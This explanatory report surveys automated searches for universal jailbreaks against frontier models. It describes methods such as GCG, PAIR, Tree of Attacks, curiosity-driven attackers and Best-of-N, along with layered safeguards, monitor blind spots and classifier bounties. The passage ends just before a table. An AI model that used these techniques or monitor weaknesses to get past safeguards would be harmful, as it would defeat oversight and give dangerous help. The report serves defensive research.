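# Automated Search for Universal Jailbreaks and Continuous Red-Teaming of Frontier AI Models

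## Universal jailbreaks and the layers that guard a deployed model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help its developer wants it to refuse, such as a method for growing a dangerous virus or working code for breaking into a power company's network. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use three kinds of safeguards against both. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run programs that check conversations as they happen, and suspend accounts.

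Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or inviting others to attack it, to find its weaknesses. Human specialists have normally done this work. In automated red-teaming, software (usually another AI model) writes, runs and scores the attacks. Since 2026 the leading laboratories have used large amounts of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, each equal to an hour's work by one Nvidia A100 chip, on its GPT-5.6 models of July 2026.

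OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a fully robust model is probably impossible. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks difficult to find, and Anthropic also hopes that it and its partners will find the serious ones first. How much an automated search helps with these aims depends on what it attacks and how it measures success.

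### Why universal jailbreaks do the most damage

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model by how much harmful behaviour they unlock. Some yield only content that is very unlikely to be harmful, which a filter was blocking as a precaution. Others yield one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers this kind the most concerning. An attacker who finds one can reuse it across that class instead of finding a new trick for every request.

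The difference grows with the length of the task. Much serious misuse would involve agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves over many turns, issuing commands and reading the results. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who had to jailbreak each turn separately would face exponentially rising difficulty. If a one-off trick succeeds nine times in ten at each turn, the chance of getting through fifty turns without a refusal is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one per cent. (An attacker who can retry a refused turn will do better, though retries take time and leave evidence.) A universal jailbreak largely avoids this compounding, because whatever worked on the first turn tends to work on the rest. OpenAI expects something similar in biology, where an attacker would probably need repeated,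 tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would be a real obstacle.

A universal jailbreak can also spread to people who could never have invented it. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, reports that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain that FAR.AI tested. This is good evidence that the difficulty of discovering a technique offers no protection once the technique is public. Because DeepSeek's built-in safeguards were weak, the result is poor evidence about how hard it is to break a heavily guarded model.

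### The layers around GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI surrounds them with several layers of safeguards so that an attacker who defeats one should still face another.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal training. OpenAI trains the models on real and synthetic examples to decline prohibited requests. For biology, it keeps this training separate from that of its monitoring classifiers, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. With no other safeguard running, Sol responded safely to severe biology prompts 94.3% of the time, slightly down from 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It avoided needlessly refusing benign biology prompts 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. Both changes made the model slightly more permissive, which leaves more unsafe responses for the other layers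 to catch.

While Sol or Terra generates an answer, activation classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes to produce each word. (A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that flags or blocks what looks harmful.) If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms harm, the system ends the answer; otherwise the text resumes. Because activations differ from model to model, OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each. Anthropic also monitors activations and gives two reasons in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*: reusing numbers the model has already computed requires little extra computation, with the whole system adding about 1%, and an attacker finds it harder to manipulate a model's internal state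 than its final output.

All three versions also sit behind a two-tier monitor that scans every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful, and passes relevant conversations to the second tier. There, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner classifies responses using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. This saves compute because most conversations never reach the reasoner. The classifier can also raise many false alarms, since a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The weakness is that the reasoner never checks a conversation that goes unflagged.

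OpenAI measured the recall of this whole hierarchy, which is the share of test examples the monitor flagged out of all those it should have flagged. Overall recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports 87.7% and 74.9% for prompts, and 89.7% and 79.8% for generated text. The overall figures are higher, which suggests that the two checks catch partly different cases.

OpenAI built the test set to be difficult, using borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples. Recall on ordinary misuse could well be higher. It could be much lower against someone who deliberately searches for the monitor's blind spots, and a universal jailbreak is a way to exploit the same blind spot repeatedly. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%.

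Account enforcement works more slowly, using patterns across conversations that are not visible in any single message. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand, monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking, or suspend it. Companies that build products on GPT-5.6 can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Each clumsy attempt adds to an attacker's record and makes enforcement more likely.

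The last layer is vetted access. Security professionals and biologists have legitimate reasons to ask for things that look dangerous, so OpenAI runs two programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Trusted Access for Biology Research, that give verified users a more permissive configuration. OpenAI still monitors these users and withholds the highest-risk help. The programmes count as a safeguard because they let OpenAI be stricter with everyone else. They also make verified accounts more attractive to steal, and OpenAI requires extra account security from individual members of the cyber programme.

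### The cost of refusing harmless users

Any developer can make a model harder to jailbreak by making it refuse more requests. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The company acknowledges that they create friction for legitimate users, and it offers them an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately builds in a "safety margin" by setting its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still yields nothing dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. When Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that the classifier would also flag more routine coding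 and debugging work.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals adds up, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Anthropic's newer classifier system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 500 in every million. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks therefore means little without the model's refusal rate on harmless requests. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now scores models on both together (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

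### Measuring an attack

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of test requests or tasks on which it obtains the forbidden help. Rates that count different things are not easily compared. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by a company that tests AI models, put the chance that a single attempt would break OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted tasks solved from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, while evading every safeguard across hundreds of tool calls, which is much harder to achieve.

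An attacker also needs the model to answer well once it is past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily, for instance with a cipher, that the model does the work badly, and this drop in performance is called capability loss. At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* by applying 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions and comparing the scores with those for the plain questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort, partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot.

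In a preliminary test on an agent task, however, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of about 40%. That average is a poor guide to how much protection long tasks offer, because attackers can choose jailbreaks that reduce performance less. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks using the best jailbreak that OpenAI's search found, compared with 83.6% without it. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on capability loss when they argue that a model is safe.

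Results also depend on what the attacker can see. With black-box access, a tester sees only what an ordinary user sees, which is either an answer to the prompt or a block. Grey-box access adds some of the system's internals. OpenAI showed its outside testers the safety reasoner's chain of thought and live classifier labels, and also gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the exact wording of its policies. A tester who can see which classifier fired, and why, learns from every failure instead of having to guess like a real attacker. Grey-box testing is therefore better for finding vulnerabilities to fix, but an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours to find the same ones.

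### How an automated search works

An automated search needs a proposer, a target, a judge, a memory and a budget. The proposer, typically a language model, writes a candidate attack. The target may be the bare model or the full deployment with all its layers. The judge scores the target's response. The memory stores what worked or nearly worked, so the proposer can build on it in the next round. The budget, measured in queries, money or GPU hours, determines when the search stops. A search that finds no successful attack shows only that this proposer found none within this budget.

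OpenAI's internal attacker GPT-Red follows this pattern. It sends a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts, dropping what fails and building on what works (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It mainly looks for prompt injections, in which an attacker's text tries to override the instructions a model should be following, but the loop is the same as for jailbreaks. OpenAI trained it by self-play, rewarding the attacker model for eliciting a valid failure and defender models for resisting. In a design like this, much of the memory is in the proposer itself, because training changes its behavior. Other searches leave the proposer unchanged and use their compute for more attempts. Both kinds of search can stop making progress. OpenAI noted in earlier work that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work.

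The judge is the part of a search most likely to ruin it unnoticed. A lenient judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Earlier studies that Zhu and colleagues review found that many jailbroken answers appeared to comply but had poor content, and that many others were made up. Counting these answers inflates the attack success rate in a one-off test. It does more harm in a search, because the proposer moves towards whatever the judge rewards and the budget goes on refining attacks that obtain nothing useful. Engineers may then tighten the safeguards against these attacks, making the model less useful to harmless users.

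An overly strict judge fails in the other direction. Early in a search almost everything fails, and partial successes are the only clue to where a working attack might lie; a judge that scores them all as zero leaves the proposer wandering. It can also make a system look safer than it is. The test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) required answers to all eight target queries in detail comparable to an undefended model's, and no attack managed it in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. An attack that extracted six of the eight would have failed that test and still have been worth having. (Testers disagree about where to set the bar for "universal".)

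OpenAI set up two rounds of judging for its outside testers. The first applied a quick rubric to several examples, and the second used long tasks such as CyberGym to test the attacks that passed. Long tasks are slow and expensive to run, but a model can't solve them with a fluent wrong answer.

### Why the search continues after release

Before releasing a model, a laboratory can look for weaknesses and still change both the model's training and the filters around it. Before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had reported in the model, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

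After release, many more people search for jailbreaks with their own methods and budgets, and the laboratory cannot rely on them to report what they find. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. The safeguards also change after release. Anthropic has adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests than at launch, and each such change shifts the boundary that earlier searches tested.

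Attackers also improve, including the laboratory's own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new wave of red-teaming for Astra, the more capable model that followed GPT-5.6, using the company's latest automated attackers. It also describes regression tests, which replay the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that they still fail. Such a test would have caught the old public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

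## 2022 to 2024: the first automated searches

Until 2022, people testing chatbots mostly wrote the questions by hand, which limited how many failures they could find. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one language model to write the questions for another. They put half a million of these questions to a chatbot built on a 280-billion-parameter model. A smaller model, which they had trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

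The chatbot had no refusal training to defeat, and only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, so these weren't jailbreaks in the later sense. But the experiment already had a proposer, a target and a judge, and it ran into a problem that has troubled automated red-teaming ever since. The question-writer found one approach that worked and kept repeating it. When Perez and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply, its success rate rose above 40%, but by then 78% of its questions contained the same word.

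Most searches since then belong to one of three families. Optimisation-based search edits a prompt piece by piece, using a signal computed inside the target model. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model. Test-time search uses its computing power to make more attempts, without training a model.

### Optimising the text

The best-known optimisation-based search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It varies a short string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) attached to a forbidden request. Its signal is the probability that the target's reply will begin by complying. Formally, the search looks for the string *x* that minimises

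L(x) = −log p(compliant opening | request, x)

Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust one slightly, as it could the brightness of a pixel. Instead it uses the gradient of L to estimate which single-token swaps would help most, tests 512 of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Choosing about twenty tokens over 500 rounds takes about 256,000 evaluations of the target.

Zou and colleagues added up the loss over many requests to make the string universal. A string optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta.

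Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for commercial systems. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised strings on open models and tested them on commercial ones. They counted an attack as successful if any of several strings worked on a request. By that measure, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They suspected that the strings transferred so well to the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

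Transfer has since become much less effective. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for GCG of 12.5% on GPT-4o and 3.0% on Claude 3.5. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over readable text instead. Their own gradient attack nevertheless succeeded 96% of the time against one defence that relied on a protective prompt. A laboratory testing its own model has the weights, so it doesn't depend on transfer.

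### Attackers that revise their prompts

Later in 2023, two groups built searches that need only black-box access. The first, PAIR, uses the basic search loop. After each failed attempt, the attacker model receives its previous prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score, and writes a new prompt. PAIR searches over prompts in ordinary language, guided by the judge's score, and its compute goes to running the three models.

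In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per request, split into 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each. PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of requests and Google's Gemini Pro on 73%, but Claude 1 on only 3% and Claude 2 on none. Its successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average.

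*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a branching tree. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they are sent to the target, and the attacker revises the best of the rest in the next round. This raised the success rate on GPT-4 from PAIR's 60% to 90%, with fewer queries. Removing the branching cut success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. When the evaluator's pruning was removed instead, success stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search used nearly twice as many queries.

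Chao and colleagues had already found that PAIR worked better with many short conversations than with a few long ones. Hu and colleagues dropped revision altogether. Their attacker writes a thousand or more prompts for a request in one batch, and they keep the ones that work best on small open models. With similar compute, this beat step-by-step refinement and reached success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5. Both targets were old by 2026, but the result suggests that a good part of PAIR's success came from trying many times rather than from learning from each refusal.

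PAIR's reported success rate varies from paper to paper. Mehrotra and colleagues give it 78% on GPT-4o, while Hu and colleagues give it 39%; different requests and judges may explain much of the gap. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work and found that changing only the length of the reply being judged could change a success rate by up to 30%. They therefore built a common set of harmful requests and ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well against all of them, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

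### Training an attacker without repetition

Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights using a reward from the judge. It needs only the target's replies, but a great many of them. Most of the computing goes into training, and producing each new attack afterward takes little compute.

The repetition that Perez and colleagues saw follows from the reward. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain that once a few prompts score well, training makes those prompts more likely, and nothing encourages the attacker to look for others. Their remedy was to pay for novelty. In simplified form, their attacker maximises

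R − βD + λH + μB

where R is the harmfulness of the reply, D is how far the attacker has drifted from the model it started as, H is the randomness of its output, and B is higher the less a prompt resembles earlier ones in wording and meaning. The Greek letters set the weight of each term. The resulting attacker produced more varied prompts than earlier trained attackers, and its success rate was as good or better.

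*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits automated red-teaming into two steps. First, a language model generates many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then learns to achieve them over a series of attempts, and is rewarded both for succeeding and for differing in style from its earlier attempts. Varied attacks are also better for training defences, and variety became more important in 2026, when laboratories began patching released models from a few examples.

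Trained attackers have since become a serious threat to models that developers train to resist known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used one to break Circuit Breakers, a defence that relies on such training, on every HarmBench request they tried. OpenAI's GPT-Red is also a trained attacker.

### Success rises with the number of attempts

The simplest test-time search has no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues made small random changes to the form of a request, sent it, had a judge check the answer, and repeated until an attempt succeeded or N attempts had failed. The method doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. They ran it on 159 HarmBench requests and manually reviewed the answers the judge flagged. The table gives the share of requests on which it succeeded.

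| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.4% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | 78.0% | 49.7% |

Across models, success roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left-hand side is zero when every request succeeds, so the formula describes how quickly the search approaches complete success. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It predicts 62.5% at 1,000 attempts, almost exactly what Hughes and colleagues measured. On this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) by nearly half.

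Hughes and colleagues also used the law to predict the success rate on text after 10,000 attempts from the results of the first 1,000. Their average error was 4.4 percentage points, although they underestimated the rate for the models that were easiest to break.

Progress slows because the easier requests are broken early and the harder ones remain. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 attempts per request broke 33.5% of requests. If all requests had been equally hard, each attempt would have had a 0.8% chance of success, and 1,000 attempts would have broken more than 99.9% of them. In fact, 1,000 attempts broke 62.7%. Compounding an average single-attempt rate therefore overestimates how many requests a longer search will break.

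So a success rate also means very little unless the testing budget is reported with it. Best-of-N succeeded on about half of requests to both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the GPT-4o result took 100 attempts per request and cost about $9, while the Gemini result took 10,000 and cost about $3,400. A developer could make either model look safer by stopping the test sooner. The number of attempts doesn't fully describe the budget either, because a better method needs fewer attempts for the same result. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another technique, they needed 274 attempts to reach a success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had previously taken 6,000.

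Later work disputes the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at very large N to the small size of the test sets. This is plausible because only about eight of the 159 requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts on GPT-4o mini, so the end of that curve depends on very few cases. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that N is meaningful only if the attempts really differ, and recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

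Best-of-N is less useful to a real attacker than its success rates imply. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had worked once again, unchanged, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time. The search also has to start over for every request, so it doesn't produce a universal jailbreak. Account monitoring should detect the thousands of failed attempts.

### Classifiers at the end of 2024

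By the end of 2024 it was clear that automated attacks could easily beat refusal training. The evidence on separate classifiers was mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues had still achieved a high success rate against models protected by Llama Guard, an openly available classifier from Meta, using fewer than 50 queries per request. But it was not known whether an automated search could beat a much stronger classifier.

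In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied an easier defense problem, stopping a model from helping anyone make a bomb. They counted a classifier as broken if it would have to refuse more than 5% of harmless requests to stop every successful attack. Of the five existing classifiers they tested, a version of PAIR adapted to evade classifiers broke only the two configurations of Llama Guard 2. A random search that used the classifiers' output probabilities broke all four of the smaller ones. The fifth, which used GPT-4o, was too expensive to attack that way, but a handwritten attack broke it.

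Wang and colleagues then built their own classifier, which reads the whole exchange and reasons through a checklist before classifying it. It withstood thousands of automated attempts, but one human-written jailbreak from an existing collection of 321 broke it.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues partly answered this question with an automated search that could see each filter's confidence score. It got past three filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. However, these filters were built to catch prompt injections, and at least three of them were small models, so the result doesn't show how well a large classifier trained on one kind of harm would resist such a search. On a selected set of tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time and human contestants succeeded every time, though the comparison favors the humans because a success by any of the more than 500 entrants counted.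 Still, people remained harder to defend against than automated search, and Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of human attacks when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers.

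## 2025 to early 2026: classifiers tested by thousands of human hours

Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. Over the next year it tested successive versions mainly by paying people to attack them, and used the hours those people spent as evidence that its models were safe enough to release.

### Training classifiers from written rules

The training begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted from forbidden content. The chemical-weapons constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, the classifiers refuse too many harmless questions.

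A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rephrases these examples so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. Anthropic also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and added them to the training data. Automated red-teaming therefore supplied examples for this defence from the start. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data.

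Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, and it has the harder job, because it can't take back a dangerous sentence that the user has already seen. It therefore learns to predict from the first part of an answer whether the whole will turn out harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), training minimises

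λN + Σ BCE(y, p(t)), summed over t = 1, …, T

p(t) is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the chance that the full answer is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p(t) moves away from y. N is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. The system stops the answer when p(t) crosses a threshold.

### A fixed test and a bounty

For an automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get around classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers running. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

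More than half of the prompts used techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers hadn't just memorised them. But Anthropic fixed the prompts in advance, so no attacker could learn from a block and try again. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues showed that tests of this kind can be very misleading. Most of the 12 published defences they studied had reported attack success rates near zero, but searches adapted to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

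Anthropic had already tested an earlier prototype with human attackers, who can adapt. It advertised a bounty through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of those invited, 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

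No participant found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports that Anthropic received answered more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic describes the effort as over 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs calibrated with participants' self-reported hours, and the self-reports may have inflated it. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour at the central estimate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks, particularly since participants could stop once they had half the detail.

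The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version in the automated test took less compute to run and refused far less, so no single system had both passed the bounty and achieved the low refusal rate.

The bounty also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automated grader, for example with long answers that happened to match its checklist, and contained less useful help than their scores implied. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

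### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic bases its main figures on the 339 who got past at least the first question. Those 339 held more than 300,000 chats and spent a total of about 3,700 hours.

The system held for the first five days. Over the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It considered another to be borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply pieces of the final answer. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

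In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

The one success in 3,700 hours shows that a universal jailbreak existed, but it is too little evidence to estimate how much weaker this system was than the prototype.

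### The argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make or obtain these weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had not determined whether the model was that capable, and applied the protections as a precaution. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company sets out why it considered them sufficient. The argument has six main premises:

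1. A non-expert would need a model's help over weeks or months, with dozens of queries.
2. To get that help, they would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. The ones that people do find usually make the answers worse.
5. Anthropic will notice when one becomes available.
6. It can then fix the weakness quickly.

From these, Anthropic concludes that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on 10 to 20% of days or fewer. It considers other routes unlikely, such as buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's access or stealing the model.

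Experts judge that prolonged help is necessary, but Anthropic says it is uncertain about this. Someone might get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help from the model. Anthropic left such cases out of its main analysis and is less confident that its safeguards would prevent them.

The evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find comes from the bounty and the public challenge. Anthropic estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. This average excludes everyone who failed. Dividing all 3,700 hours by four gives about 925 hours per success, which is a better guide to what an ordinary participant could expect. But the 50-hour average is the relevant figure for a jailbreak that spreads publicly, because only one skilled person has to find it.

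The classifiers Anthropic was about to deploy were smaller than the system that had withstood the bounty and set to refuse fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic also had to show that the earlier testing was relevant to them. It replayed successful attacks from that testing. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. The new system was therefore at least as good against old attacks, but nobody had yet spent thousands of hours looking for new ones.

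To test whether jailbreaks make answers worse, Anthropic ran a trial with 24 people who had scientific training but no experience in biology. Each had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight used a model without safeguards, and eight used a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better.

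That result is encouraging, but it covers one jailbreak and very few people, and Anthropic warns against applying it to all jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues later found that stronger models lose much less of their ability, which weakens this premise considerably.

Anthropic had better evidence that it could make repairs quickly. It took attacks from the first half of the bounty, had a model write variations on them, and retrained the classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deployment could add days. Retraining also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected a more fundamental weakness to take weeks or months to repair.

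The estimate of one day in five to ten is 36 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak stayed usable for ten days, the estimate would allow for roughly four to seven a year. A single jailbreak that took three months to fix would exceed it. Anthropic does not derive the estimate from a formula, so it is best read as a forecast.

The argument also depends on the classifiers running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the company's later disclosure that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this gap.

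### Turning hours into an estimate of risk

Anthropic's argument was mostly qualitative. In the same month, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) used an imaginary company to show how a developer might quantify such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The company gives its red-teamers a representative set of harmful requests and records how many each person gets answered over time. It doesn't ban their accounts during the test, because bans would make the results erratic. Instead, it tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a separate team needed to get around a ban. The company then compares the resulting effort with how long amateurs would be willing to persist, and estimates how much harm the model would add. It repeats the evaluation after release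 and restricts the model before the estimate passes a limit set in advance.

The calculation gives a reason to count hours, because most amateurs have little to gain from trying to get past the safeguards if doing so takes longer than the model's help would save. But it depends on the red-teamers being, on average, more competent than individual amateurs, with comparable resources and good incentives. Clymer and colleagues define an amateur as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Comparing red-teamers with amateurs is reasonable as long as attackers work by hand.

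*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving red teams extra advantages to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make. It adds that red-teaming can measure how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, but relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, soon found weaknesses that the bounty hunters had missed. Anthropic gave them unguarded models, documentation and live classifier scores. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the individual exploit. They also built software that improved a weak jailbreak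 until it became an effective universal one, so part of the search was already automatic by September 2025, though it still started from an existing attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, addresses a flaw in the original design. The first classifiers examined prompts and answers separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. The paper replaces them with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute.

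Anthropic then reduced the computation needed in two steps. It first put a small classifier in front of the large one, as in OpenAI's two-tier monitor, then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations. The probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

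The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

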